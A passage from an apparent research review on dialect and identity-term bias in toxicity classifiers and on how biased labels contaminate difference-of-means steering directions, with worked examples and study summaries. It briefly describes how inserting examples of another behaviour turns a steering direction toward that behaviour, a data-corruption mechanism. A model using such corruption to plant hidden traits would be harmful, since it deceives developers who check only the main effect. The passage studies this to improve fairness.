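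The comparison between drag queens and white nationalists partly reflects what Perspective measures. Jigsaw defines toxicity as rudeness that would make someone leave a conversation. A white nationalist can write politely, so a low score is consistent with that definition and makes a poor benchmark. The drag queens' high scores are better evidence of a mistake, because friends who trade mock insults are not driving each other away.

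HateCheck, a set of test cases that Paul Röttger and others published in 2021, covers reclaimed slurs. It includes sentences that use the same word differently, such as "That's only natural for a queer like you" and "We fought hard for queer rights." Röttger's team tested two research models and two commercial services, including Perspective. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, which also evaluates five open systems in eleven languages, reports that the commercial services did worst and that the four models classified only about 18% to 40% of the harmless reclaimed-slur cases correctly, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

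The same four models handled harmless profanity, as in "That's a great fucking idea", almost perfectly. This fits the arithmetic above, because friendly swearing is common in ordinary text, unlike the friendly use of slurs. It is also compatible with the evidence that swear words drive the over-flagging of African American English, because the classifiers in that research mostly labeled the tweets offensive or abusive, which is a lower threshold than hateful.

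### Identity terms in newer services

In 2024, Hartmann, Oueslati and their co-authors tested five commercial moderation services, from OpenAI, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Jigsaw, with about five million queries. In one experiment, they took sentences that mention a marginalised group and swapped in the matching majority group, using 34 pairs of words. This gave them 25,738 pairs of artificial sentences and 9,190 pairs from HateXplain.

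LGBTQ terms raised the scores in every service and both sets of sentences. The word "gay" had the largest effect. On a scale from 0 to 1, harmless sentences scored on average 0.24 higher with it than with its majority counterpart. Broader LGBTQ labels added only 0.05. The effects for women and Black people were comparatively small, and words for Latino people mostly scored slightly lower than words for white people. OpenAI's service showed the least bias overall.

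The researchers also read 928 harmless texts that the services had flagged. Between 6% (Perspective) and 27% (Microsoft) of each service's errors were neutral sentences that seemed to have been flagged only because they named a group. Reclaimed slurs made up at most 10% of the errors, possibly only because the test data contained few of them.

In *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2024) tested five systems on a wider range of text. They used 543,859 comments and posts and 23,722 longer texts, mostly film and television plots. The systems were Perspective, Google's and OpenAI's moderation services, Meta's guard model Llama Guard, and Anthropic's general-purpose model Claude with a moderation prompt. The plots had no human toxicity labels, so the researchers used age ratings and counted any plot rated suitable for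 13- or 14-year-olds as acceptable.

Their measure of "speech suppression" for a group is a ratio:

suppression = (false positive rate for texts about the group) / (false positive rate for all texts)

A value of 2 means a system flags acceptable texts about the group twice as often as acceptable texts in general. For Google and Perspective, which return scores instead of a yes or no, the researchers compared median scores in the same way. The table gives the group with the highest ratio for each system.

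| System | Comments and posts | Longer texts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google | Non-Christian religions, 1.20 | Non-Christian religions, 3.58 |
| Perspective | LGBT people, 1.58 | Men, 1.22 |
| OpenAI (flags) | Non-Christian religions, 2.19 | Men, 5.05 |
| Llama Guard | White people, 2.33 | Non-Christian religions, 2.35 |
| Claude | White people, 1.97 | Men, 2.96 |

It's surprising that men and white people appear in this table. The groups are the people the texts are about, not the people who wrote them, and a comment about white people is often part of an argument about race. The researchers read a sample of the longer texts that were wrongly flagged and found that violence was the most common theme, so the result for men may be due more to action plots than to the word "men".

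The ratios are also hard to interpret without the underlying error rates. OpenAI's service wrongly flagged only 3% of the acceptable longer texts, so a ratio of 5.05 for texts about men means it wrongly flagged about 15% of them. Claude wrongly flagged 8% of the longer texts overall and about 25% of those about men. On comments and posts, Claude's overall error rate was 60%. Multiplying that by 1.97 would give more than 100%, so the two figures can't describe the same pool of text, and the 1.97 is best ignored.

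To isolate the effect of the identity terms, Proebsting and colleagues looked separately at the template phrases that Dixon's team had published years before. Perspective had a ratio of 3.6 for LGBT terms and 2.28 for "straight" terms, even though Jigsaw had built that test. OpenAI had trained its service partly on similar templates, which helped for most groups. Its ratio was 0.1 or lower for seven of the nine groups, but still 3.59 for LGBT terms and 1.83 for straight ones. Llama Guard and Claude did not over-flag LGBT terms (0.89 and 0.70). Llama Guard's worst ratio was 1.75, for non-white groups, and Claude's was 5.15, for white people.

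A bias that researchers described in 2018 was still measurable in 2024, most consistently for words about sexual orientation, but it was no longer the same across systems. Anyone who uses a moderation system to sort texts for a steering direction would therefore have to test that particular system.

### What in-group readers think of reclaimed slurs

An identity term like "gay" in a neutral sentence has an obvious correct label, but a reclaimed slur may not. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (April 2026), Chance, Pattichis and colleagues asked members of the targeted communities to judge 300 social media posts, 100 each containing the n-word, the f-word (here an anti-gay slur) and the b-word ("bitch"). The researchers chose posts from Twitter and existing hate-speech datasets that a toxicity classifier had rated either very high or very low.

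Twenty-one people completed the task, six to nine for each slur. All belonged to a community that had reclaimed the slur they judged. For each post, they answered seven questions, including whether the slur was reclaimed, whether it was derogatory, and whether they would want a moderation system to report the post as hate speech. They answered the last question twice, once supposing the author belonged to the community and once supposing the author did not.

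The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If two answers drawn at random from the whole dataset differ 50% of the time, and two answers about the same post differ 40% of the time, alpha is 1 − 0.4/0.5 = 0.2. Researchers usually want about 0.8 before they rely on a set of labels. Averaged over all seven questions, Chance and colleagues got 0.06 for the n-word, 0.15 for the f-word and 0.21 for the b-word. The table shows four of the questions.

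| Question | n-word | f-word | b-word |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What kind of reclaimed use, if any? | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| Is it derogatory? | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| Report it if the author is in-group? | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Report it if the author is an outsider? | −0.06 | 0.24 | 0.25 |

These values are very low. The first question offered two kinds of reclaimed use, pride and camaraderie, which annotators found hard to tell apart. But merging the two barely improved agreement, with an alpha of −0.025 for the n-word, 0.096 for the f-word and 0.211 for the b-word.

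Alpha can be low even when annotators mostly agree. If nearly everyone gives the same answer to nearly every post, the disagreement expected by chance is also tiny, so a few differing answers can push alpha to zero. That may explain the −0.06 for posts by outsiders who use the n-word, since most annotators probably wanted those posts reported.

The sample is also small and unusual. The researchers recruited six annotators through Black in AI, Queer in AI and Women in Machine Learning, networks for people who work in the field. In a group this small, one person with unusual views can shift the result a good deal. Some participants spoke English as a second language, and nobody received training. The researchers say the group does not represent its communities. Some disagreement also came from posts that did not belong in the study, such as one where the b-word referred to a dog. A larger panel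 could therefore produce different values, but a change from 0.06 to 0.8 would require a very large error.

Chance and colleagues compared the annotators with Perspective. For each post, they measured the gap between the share of annotators who wanted it reported and Perspective's "identity attack" score. For the n-word, the average gap was 0.42 when annotators supposed the author was in-group and 0.14 when they supposed the author was an outsider. In effect, Perspective scored posts with the n-word as if outsiders had written them, and none scored below 0.40. One of the largest gaps was for a cheerful post about being drunk with friends. For the f-word, the gaps were about equal (0.31 in-group and 0.30 outsider), and for the b-word, Perspective was slightly closer to the in-group judgments (0.18 against 0.22). The comparison treats Perspective's score as the probability that people would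 report the post, which is a rough assumption.

### The end of Perspective and the systems that follow it

Jigsaw will close Perspective after 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw offers no help with migration and names no successor, saying only that various tools took inspiration from Perspective. The closure also affects research, because many researchers have used Perspective to measure how toxic a language model's output is. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) discuss what the closure means for such measurements.

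Platforms are turning to language models instead. Chance and Chang (2026) tested whether these handle reclaimed slurs any better in *Policy Over Purpose*. They compared eight systems against Perspective as a baseline, using the 300 posts from the April study and treating the annotators' majority vote as the right answer. Four of the systems were made for moderation: OpenAI's Omni-Moderation, Meta's Llama Guard 3, Google's ShieldGemma and the Allen Institute for AI's WildGuard. The other four were general-purpose: GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and WildChat.

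The systems agreed poorly with the majority vote. Their Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 across all posts. They did best on the b-word. On the n-word, nearly every system scored below zero, and the highest score, from Llama 3.1, was 0.04. A program that always answered "reclaimed" would be right about 59% of the time, because that share of the posts counted as reclaimed. Only GPT-4o and Omni-Moderation beat that, and only with extra definitions in the prompt. Models built for moderation did no better as a group than general-purpose ones.

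The n-word result is weaker evidence about the systems than it seems. The annotators' agreement on whether the n-word was reclaimed was −0.025, so six other people might well have produced a different majority vote, and no system could reliably match an answer that unstable.

WildGuard's result doesn't depend on the majority vote, because it flagged all of the reclaimed posts and nearly all of the derogatory ones as harmful, barely distinguishing between posts. The Allen Institute built WildGuard to judge requests that people send to chatbots, not social media posts. The result therefore shows that WildGuard is unsuitable for moderating such posts, but doesn't show that it fails at its intended job.

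Several other systems also measure something different from what the annotators judged. Llama Guard classifies a text as safe or unsafe, ShieldGemma estimates the probability that it breaks a written policy, and Perspective gives it an identity-attack score. Chance and Chang counted a text as "derogatory" if Llama Guard classified it as unsafe, if ShieldGemma's probability exceeded 0.5 or if Perspective's score reached 0.7. Some of the apparent errors may come from this conversion, because a post can use a slur affectionately and still be unsafe for another reason, such as a threat. The general-purpose models also date from around 2024, so the audit can't show how the much stronger models of late 2026 would do.

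### Adding definitions to the prompt

Chance and Chang also tried adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the models' prompts. They call this "steering", although they did not edit the models' activations. They could not test Llama Guard and WildGuard this way, because the output format of these models does not change with the prompt.

The definitions improved the results for GPT-4o, Omni-Moderation, Gemma 2 and ShieldGemma and made them worse for Llama 3.1 and WildChat. The longer prompt also told the general-purpose models to assume that the author belonged to the community, as the annotators had when they judged whether a slur was reclaimed. The short prompt left this out, so some of the improvement may come from asking the models the same question as the annotators.

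After the researchers added a statement to ShieldGemma's policy that reclaimed language is not a violation, its F1 score for finding reclaimed uses rose from 0.45 to 0.64. But the model had mostly become more lenient. Its estimated probability of a violation fell by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed posts and 0.06 for derogatory ones, and for the n-word the two drops were almost the same, at 0.15 and 0.13. Being more lenient raises the F1 score when most of the posts are reclaimed, but it also lets more real abuse through. A program that called every post reclaimed would have an F1 of about 0.74, higher than ShieldGemma's improved score.

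### Is there a correct label for a direction to learn?

A difference of means requires every post to be sorted as toxic or harmless, but the April study suggests that another panel from the same community would often sort posts with reclaimed slurs differently. The direction computed from those labels would then depend partly on who was on the panel. Collecting more votes would give a steadier estimate of the majority view, but it would not settle the disagreement. One trans person interviewed by Chance and colleagues did not reclaim the f-word and saw it as belonging mainly to gay men. A gay man might read a post containing the word as friendly when this interviewee did not, and neither would be making a labelling error.

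Annotators often gave different answers about the same post depending on whether they imagined its author as an insider or an outsider. A model that receives only the text computes the same activations whoever wrote it, so the post has one position along the toxicity direction. Earlier messages in a conversation might reveal who is speaking, and the activations could then differ, but a direction built from isolated comments is based on no examples of that difference.

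This doesn't make all toxicity labels arbitrary. Annotators agreed more about whether a slur was derogatory than about whether it was reclaimed, and most comments in the Jigsaw collections presumably contain no slur. "Some people are gay" is harmless whoever writes it, so a direction that scores it as toxic is wrong. With reclaimed slurs, community members could correct some plain mistakes, such as a high score for a British post about cigarettes. But a direction trained on their majority vote would still impose one reading on people who disagree.

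## How does bias in the labels get into a steering direction?

A difference-of-means steering direction is the difference between the average activations of texts labelled toxic and texts labelled harmless, so it picks up dialect whenever African American English is more common in the toxic group. Crowdworkers create such a gap when they label the dialect toxic too often, and a skewed sample can create one even if every label is right. The size of the gap in real training sets is less certain, and researchers have mostly tested the mechanism on other material, such as sentiment labels, topics and pictures of people.

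### The derivation

Suppose that a model's activation for a text is a sum of separate parts:

h = b + Hu + Ad + r

Here b is the part that all texts share. H is 1 if the text is harmful and 0 if it isn't, and u is the vector that harm adds. A is 1 if the text is in African American English and 0 if it is in Standard American English, and d is the vector that the dialect adds. Everything else, such as the topic, goes into r.

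Now average the activations of all the texts labelled toxic. H becomes p(toxic), the share of those texts that really are harmful, and A becomes q(toxic), the share in African American English. The texts labelled harmless have their own shares, p(harmless) and q(harmless). Subtracting one average from the other removes b, and it also removes r if the two groups are alike in all other respects. What remains is the toxicity direction:

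v = [p(toxic) − p(harmless)]u + [q(toxic) − q(harmless)]d

The second term, the dialect part, equals the dialect vector times the gap in dialect share between the two groups, whatever caused the gap. It disappears only if the gap is zero or the dialect adds nothing to the activation.

The same formula applies to identity terms. Borkan and colleagues reported a toxicity rate of 8% for Civil Comments overall and 28% for comments tagged as referring to homosexual people. These rates imply that the tagged comments are about 4.5 times as common in the toxic group as in the harmless one. Some of that gap reflects real abuse of gay people, but the steering direction includes the whole gap.

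### An example with 1,000 posts

In an invented set of 1,000 posts, 200 are in African American English, and 20% of the posts in each dialect are harmful. Crowdworkers label every harmful post as toxic, but they also label as toxic 20% of the harmless posts in African American English and 5% of the other harmless posts.

| Posts | Labelled toxic | Labelled harmless |
| --- | --- | --- |
| African American English, harmful | 40 | 0 |
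| African American English, harmless | 32 | 128 |
| Standard American English, harmful | 160 | 0 |
| Standard American English, harmless | 32 | 608 |
| Total | 264 | 736 |

African American English makes up 72 of the 264 posts labelled toxic (27.3%) and 128 of the 736 labelled harmless (17.4%), a gap of 9.9 percentage points. Posts in each dialect are equally harmful, so the whole gap comes from the labels.

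Let harm add 2 to the activation along one axis, and let the dialect add 3 along a second axis at right angles to it. Of the posts labelled toxic, 200 in 264 are harmful (75.8%), and none of those labelled harmless are. The difference of means is therefore

v = (0.758 × 2, 0.099 × 3) ≈ (1.52, 0.30)

Rescaled to length one, this is about (0.98, 0.19). It points mostly along the harm axis, as intended, with a modest tilt towards the dialect.

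Used as a detector, the direction gives each post a score equal to the post's activation multiplied by the direction. A harmless post in Standard American English scores 0 and a harmful one scores 1.96. A harmless post in African American English, such as the one about the brother who gets up at five, scores 0.58. This is well below the harmful post's score, but the dialect alone has raised the score 29% of the way from 0 to 1.96.

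At a steering strength of 4, every activation moves by 4 × 0.19 ≈ 0.77 along the dialect axis, which is about a quarter of the distance from African American English to Standard American English. Posts already in Standard American English move by the same amount and end up past where such posts normally lie.

We can't tell from this arithmetic how a shift of a quarter of the distance would affect the writing. The model might start replacing "be up" with "gets up", or it might not change a word until the shift is twice as large.

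### Changing the strength and the labels

The dialect shift grows in proportion to the steering strength. A strength of about 2 moves a harmful post's activation to where harmless ones lie, and also moves it 13% of the way along the dialect axis. Strength 4 pushes it almost twice as far as needed along the harm axis. Moving a post all the way to Standard American English would take a strength of nearly 16. The harm shift would then be almost eight times what was needed, and the model would probably be writing nonsense. In this example, steering would weaken the dialect well before removing it.

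If a researcher leaves v at its original length, subtracting it once moves every activation along the dialect axis by a percentage of the distance between the dialects. That percentage equals the gap in shares, here 9.9%, however strongly the model encodes the dialect.

Changing the labels or the sample has a larger effect. The table varies the data while keeping the two axes and the strength of 4 from the example.

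| Data | Dialect share, toxic group | Dialect share, harmless group | Unit direction | Shift towards Standard American English |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original example | 27.3% | 17.4% | (0.98, 0.19) | 26% |
| 8% of harmless posts mislabelled in both dialects | 20.0% | 20.0% | (1.00, 0.00) | 0% |
| 46% and 9% of harmless posts mislabelled | 34.3% | 12.9% | (0.88, 0.47) | 63% |
| Correct labels, skewed sample | 64.0% | 2.3% | (0.73, 0.68) | 91% |
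| Original error rates, but only 1% of posts in the dialect | 1.5% | 0.8% | (1.00, 0.01) | 2% |

If the crowdworkers mislabel the dialects equally, they make 64 mistakes, as many as in the original example, but the dialect part of v vanishes. The mistakes only shorten v to 1.52, from the 2 that correct labels would give. So a dataset's overall error rate is a poor guide to whether its direction is biased.

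Sap and colleagues measured the rates of 46% and 9% for a classifier trained on the Davidson tweets. If a researcher used such a classifier to label the posts, and it also caught every harmful one, a harmless post in African American English would score 1.41, not far below the 1.77 of a harmful post in Standard American English.

The skewed sample is the earlier one, in which 800 of 1,000 tweets in African American English are insulting, compared with 450 of the 9,000 others. It produces the worst direction in the table, which scores a harmless tweet in African American English higher (2.04) than a harmful one in Standard American English (1.47). Relabelling would not improve this direction, because every label is already correct.

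Conditional steering helps with some of these directions and not others. The rule that Singh and colleagues use steers an activation only if it is nearer the toxic average than the harmless average. In the original example, a harmless post in African American English is slightly nearer the harmless average (2.48 away, against 2.66 for the toxic average), so the rule does not steer it. With the classifier's labels, the post is nearer the toxic average (2.31 against 2.61), so the rule would steer every harmless post in African American English and none in Standard American English, which is arguably worse than steering everything.

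Skipping the detector can also reduce toxicity further. On GPT-2 Large, Singh and colleagues cut the rate of toxic completions from 0.25 to 0.16 with the conditional rule and to 0.11 by shifting every activation. The text became somewhat less fluent, but a developer who mainly wants less toxicity might accept that.

Experiments with deliberately corrupted data support the contrast between equal and unequal mistakes. In *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*, Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) built directions for six behaviours, such as power-seeking, from 800 pairs of answers each, then corrupted a growing share of the pairs. Replacing answers with random text shortened the difference of means but hardly turned it. Swapping labels shortened it more and turned it only slightly. Inserting examples of a different behaviour, however, turned the direction towards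 that behaviour. Harmless posts mislabelled because of their dialect resemble this last kind of corruption, since the mistakes have something in common.

The steering itself held up well until 10–20% of the data was corrupted. This is reassuring about toxicity but less so about dialect. The original example has only 6.4% wrong labels, so a developer who checked whether steering reduced toxicity would probably notice nothing wrong. Anderson and colleagues similarly argue that an inserted trait may go unnoticed because steering towards the main one still works. In a few of their tests on two larger models, however, the added examples did not increase the other behaviour.

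### Why subtracting the averages is the standard choice

It might seem careless to use a method that mixes in whatever else differs between two groups, but there is a good argument for it. Suppose an edit moves each toxic activation by some displacement δ, and the edit must bring the toxic average onto the harmless average. The average displacement then has to equal the difference between the two averages. For any set of displacements,

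average of ‖δ‖² = ‖average of δ‖² + variance of δ

The requirement fixes the first term on the right, so the total is smallest when the variance is zero. This happens when every activation moves by the same vector, the difference of means. This is a short derivation of the result that Singh and colleagues proved, and the result justifies the common practice of adding a fixed vector.

However, the edit has to match the averages of two *labelled* groups. If the groups differ in dialect, an edit that left dialect unchanged would fail to match them. The edit proved to be optimal therefore includes the dialect shift.

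Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, prove a related result for paired examples. Adding the mean of the within-pair differences turns one member of a pair into the other with a smaller average squared error than adding any other fixed vector. They note that the result depends on the quality of the dataset. They also compared methods on a Llama chat model, using multiple-choice questions about seven behaviours. On average across the behaviours, steering with the mean difference produced the target answer about 75% of the time, and steering with a classifier's weights about 57%. These results give people practical reasons to prefer the difference of means, regardless of its effect on dialect.

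### What a probe does differently

A probe's weights need not match the difference of means. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), a study of how language models represent true and false statements, gives the relation between them. If both groups have the same spread and there is unlimited data, the weights of a logistic-regression probe point along

w = Σ⁻¹v

where Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much the activations vary within each group and in which directions. Multiplying by its inverse shrinks the parts of v that lie along directions with a lot of ordinary variation.

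In the original example, dialect varies a lot within each group. If only dialect and harm vary, the formula turns (0.98, 0.19) into about (0.996, 0.087), so the dialect part shrinks by more than half. Steering along this direction at strength 4 moves an activation 12% of the way towards Standard American English instead of 26%. A real logistic probe would differ somewhat because the two groups don't have quite the same spread, but the tendency is clear. A strongly encoded dialect adds more to a difference of means, even though a probe needs only a small weight on it.

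A probe can give more weight to dialect than the difference of means does. For example, four posts could each be described by two numbers, the first for harm and the second for dialect (1 for African American English, −1 for Standard American English). The toxic posts are at (1, 1) and (3, −1), and the harmless ones are at (−1, −1) and (−3, 1). Each group is half in one dialect and half in the other, so the difference of means is (4, 0), which has no dialect component. But a probe that maximizes the margin between the groups gives the direction (0.71, 0.71), which weights dialect as heavily as harm, because the closest toxic and harmless posts are 2.83 apart along that direction, compared with 2 along the harm axis.

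The trouble comes from the borderline posts because dialect helps to tell them apart: the mildly toxic one happens to be in African American English and the nearly toxic one in Standard American English. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves more generally that a widest-margin probe puts some weight on another feature when that feature also separates the hardest cases, even if the true concept classifies every example correctly. Logistic regression approaches such a probe when the groups are perfectly separable and training goes on long enough.

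*The sign of the logistic regression coefficient* (2014) proves that, when the groups overlap, a logistic probe's weights always make an angle of less than 90 degrees with the difference of means. The probe therefore can't point the wrong way overall, but its dialect component can still be larger or smaller than that of the difference of means, or even reversed.

A probe's accuracy at sorting text is also a poor guide to how well it steers. *The Geometry of Truth* reports that probe directions and difference-of-means directions classified the test statements about equally well. The researchers then used both kinds to try to make the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 treat false statements as true, on a scale where 0 is no effect and 1 is complete success. With directions learned from statements about cities, the difference of means scored 0.77 and the probe 0.13. On the 70-billion-parameter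 version, the scores were much closer, at 0.58 and 0.55. A developer who switched to a probe because its direction had a smaller dialect part might therefore need to steer at a higher strength, which could cancel the benefit.

Another common method uses the first principal component, the direction along which the contrasting activations vary most. It doesn't reliably avoid the problem either. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) examines a task in which a model judges whether one sentence follows from another. The model's failures were concentrated in one class of answers, so a vector built from its successes and failures largely captured a preference for one label over another. A principal-component vector had the same fault.

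### Experiments on the mechanism

Singh and colleagues come closest to testing the dialect version directly. They took tweets from the collection by Blodgett and others, half in African American English and half in Standard American English, half positive and half negative. They varied the link between dialect and sentiment across sets, from one in which 50% of the positive tweets were in African American English to one in which 95% were. For each set, they trained a logistic-regression classifier to predict sentiment from the final-layer activations of Llama 2 7B.

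They measured bias as the difference between dialects in the true positive rate, combined over both sentiments. The true positive rate is the share of tweets with a given sentiment that the classifier identifies correctly.

| Dialect share, positive tweets | Dialect share, negative tweets | Gap in shares (percentage points) | Difference in true positive rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.064 |
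| 55% | 45% | 10 | 0.065 |
| 60% | 40% | 20 | 0.078 |
| 70% | 30% | 40 | 0.113 |
| 80% | 20% | 60 | 0.134 |
| 95% | 5% | 90 | 0.193 |

The bias tripled from the balanced set to the most skewed one. Accuracy also rose, from 84.5% to 90.7%, presumably because dialect had become a useful clue. The researchers shifted the activations of the Standard American English tweets by the difference between the two dialects' average activations. In the most skewed set, this reduced the bias to 0.069 and accuracy to 64.7%, so the classifier seems to have relied heavily on dialect.

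The labels in this experiment were for sentiment, not toxicity, and they came from the emojis in the tweets, so no crowdworker could have misread the dialect. The experiment shows that a correlation between dialect and labels carries over into a classifier trained on activations, but not how strong that correlation is in toxicity data. The researchers also linked African American English to *positive* labels, and they did not use the classifier to steer any text.

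The original example has a gap of about 10 percentage points. In the tweet experiment, the bias at that level was practically the same as in the balanced set. The two cases aren't strictly comparable, since a fifth of the example's invented posts are in the dialect, compared with half of the tweets. Still, this suggests that mild annotation bias might have little measurable effect, and that badly skewed samples are the greater concern.

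The best test on steered text uses topic instead of dialect. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) built directions for ten concepts, once from examples with a natural mix of topics and once from a set in which about 90% of the examples came from one topic. They used a close variant of the difference of means that subtracts the average over all the classes instead of the average of one contrasting class. With the skewed set, the direction pointed mostly toward the topic, with a cosine of 0.849 between the two (1 would mean the same direction). The steered model's score for expressing the concept in fluent, relevant text fell from 0.565 to 0.306. Removing the topic part from the direction raised the score to 0.583, so the topic part almost certainly caused the drop.

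This confirms that a skewed training set can contaminate a direction enough to make a model's writing worse. But the skew was extreme, and the score measures how much worse the text became, not whether it drifted towards the topic. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues, 2026) found that an "unsafe" direction built from safe and unsafe chatbot answers also contained components related to refusing requests.

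An unwanted trait in a steering direction is easier to see in pictures. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering*, Ekin and Gandelsman (2026) steer image generators by shifting the numbers that represent the prompt. They built an age direction from pairs of descriptions such as "a young woman" and "an old man". Moving along it changed both the age and the apparent gender of the people in the pictures, as the formula predicts when most of the old people in the data are men. The gender change shrank when they used balanced pairs ("young person" and "old person") and averaged only the words that expressed age. They made both changes together, so it isn't clear how much each one helped. Their evidence is a set of example pictures, with no count of how often the gender changed.

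Balancing the training data does not remove every irrelevant influence. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, steered two chat models on 40 sets of multiple-choice questions. They randomised whether the target answer was "A" or "B", and "Yes" or "No" where that applied, so that neither the letter nor the word was correlated with the target behaviour in the training data. Even so, steering often worked much better when the target answer had a particular letter or word, and on some datasets this explained a large part of the variation in how well steering worked. On several datasets, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half of the questions.

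There was no label gap in this case, so it can't explain these results. They point to a separate risk that even a steering direction with no dialect component could affect text in African American English more, or less, than other text. Tan and colleagues did not test dialect, so this is only a possibility.

### When the argument fails

If the two groups contain the same share of African American English, the dialect part of the direction is zero. It is also close to zero if the dialect is rare, as the last row of the earlier table shows, and this may well be true of Jigsaw's Wikipedia comments. Swear words and identity terms are more common there, and their shares also differ between the two groups, so the argument could hold for them even if it fails for grammar.

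A zero gap keeps dialect out of the steering direction only if the harm and dialect vectors are at right angles. If a model already links the dialect with hostility, the harm vector u has a dialect component, and steering along u shifts the dialect even when every label is correct.

The argument also fails when the pairs are well matched. If each toxic text has a harmless counterpart in the same dialect, d appears in both activations and cancels. In the ideal case that Im and Li describe, where every pair differs by the same vector, the mean difference equals that vector. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) notes that contrasting alternatives for the same input reduces confounding from content.

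But the pairs have to match in dialect as well as in meaning, or pairing can make the bias worse. Suppose a researcher takes 1,000 toxic posts, 200 of them in African American English, and asks people or a model to write a polite version of each. If every polite version is in Standard American English, the share of African American English differs by 20 percentage points between the toxic and polite posts, twice the gap in the original example.

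Finally, the derivation assumes that dialect adds roughly the same vector to every text at the chosen layer. If dialect shifts some activations one way and others the opposite way, the shifts cancel in the average, and the difference of means contains little of the dialect even if a more complex classifier could detect it. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) reports a similar problem for behaviours. Across 36 datasets, steering was less reliable when the differences between paired activations pointed in many directions, and the paper concludes that a single straight direction is sometimes too simple to capture a behaviour. For dialect, the tweet experiment suggests that the assumption is reasonable at the last layer of one model, because a single fixed shift removed most of the bias there. That result may not hold at middle layers, where steering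 usually happens.

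## Do language models encode dialect, and how do they treat African American English without safety steering?

Language models encode dialect clearly enough that a simple probe can tell African American English from Standard American English almost perfectly. Even without safety steering, they tend to assign higher probability to standard wording when continuing a post in African American English, and several rate text in the dialect as less articulate.

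Both findings matter for toxicity directions. Subtracting a toxicity direction can weaken a dialect only if the model represents that dialect at the layers where the steering is applied. If a steered model changes "be up" to "gets up", the steering caused the change only if the same model would have kept "be up" without steering.

### Reading the dialect from activations

In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) gave nine open chat models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families reasoning problems in two versions, one in Standard American English and one rewritten by speakers of African American English. Yang recorded each model's activation just before it answered, then trained a probe to identify the question's dialect from that activation. The probe was at least 99% accurate in every model, compared with 50% for guessing.

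Some of that success could come from how models split text into tokens, since an unusual spelling such as "buildin'" breaks into more pieces than "building". To check, Yang fed the models the same problems one character at a time. Accuracy stayed above 97% in seven of the nine models and fell furthest, to 86.4%, in the smallest Gemma. So the models carry information about dialect that doesn't depend on their usual tokens.

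A probe can detect dialect information that the model never uses when it generates text. Testing whether that information affects the output requires changing the activations and checking how the output changes.

### How models continue a post

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (July 2026) did this for dialect. The researchers took 17,495 tweets of at least ten words from the Twitter collection by Blodgett and others. Google's Gemini 3 Flash translated each tweet into Standard American English and then back into African American English. Sixteen translations failed, leaving 17,479 triplets of an original, a standard version and a back-translation. Three native speakers checked 2,000 of these triplets, and in 91.3% of cases all three agreed on whether the standard version kept the original's meaning.

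Before steering, the researchers tested six open models with 14 to 70 billion parameters: Phi-3, Phi-4, Mistral Small 3.1, Gemma-3, Llama-3.1-70B and a version of DeepSeek-R1. They cut each tweet and its translation in two, gave each model the first half as context, and checked which of the two possible second halves it favoured. After "But I ain't doing no dishes", for example, five of the six models favoured "I'm going to stay in my room" over "Imma stay in my room".

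All six models assigned lower perplexity to the standard continuations, even when the context was in African American English. The results varied more when the models were asked to pick the better continuation. After contexts in African American English, Phi-3 chose the standard continuation 69.6% of the time, Phi-4 59.9%, Mistral 56.6% and Llama 55.5%. DeepSeek-R1 chose each continuation about 50% of the time whatever the context, and Gemma-3 chose the African American English continuation 63.4% of the time.

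Dialect may not explain all of this. Gemini wrote the standard continuations, while the others are tweets as people typed them, such as "When Im On Hold For less Then 1 Minute it Would Hang Upp". The stray capitals and misspelled "up" have nothing to do with the grammar of African American English, but they are harder for a language model to predict than tidy machine prose. The back-translations, which Gemini also wrote, would have made a fairer comparison, but the researchers did not use them as continuations.

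The multiple-choice results also depend on where the researchers cut the sentences. With a different cut, Phi-4 chose the African American English continuation 60.1% of the time instead of 40.1%. The researchers explain that with this cut, the mismatched continuation often repeats or drops a word at the join, so the model rejects it for reasons unrelated to dialect. Their explanation is plausible, but the effect makes the exact percentages hard to rely on. A score based on the continuations' probabilities barely changed with the cut, so it is better evidence of a preference.

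The researchers used that score to find which dialect features go with the strongest preference for standard wording. They sorted the tweets into Harris and colleagues' four grammatical categories. Sentence patterns, especially negative concord, had the highest score in all six models. Habitual "be" and auxiliaries such as "finna" had smaller effects in the same direction.

Harris and colleagues found that the same kinds of grammar hardly affected hate-speech classifiers. Both results can be right, because a construction to which a language model assigns a low probability need not affect a classifier's output. The low probability suggests that "don't nobody ever thank him" may be fragile under steering even if no rater objects to it, since a small change could be enough to make the model produce the standard version instead. But the score is summed over every token in a continuation, so longer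 tweets tend to score higher, and tweets with negative concord may differ from the others in length or topic.

### Does the same post get the same label?

In a second test, the six models labelled the sentiment of each version as positive, negative or neutral. If a post gets different labels in the two dialects, the model may be reacting to the dialect, or the translation may have changed the tone. The researchers introduced a measure to separate these causes, conditional Dialect Group Invariance (cDGI). It uses only posts whose back-translation sounded natural to the native speakers and got the same label from the model as the original. The measure is then

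cDGI = Pr(same label for original and standard version | same label for original and back-translation)

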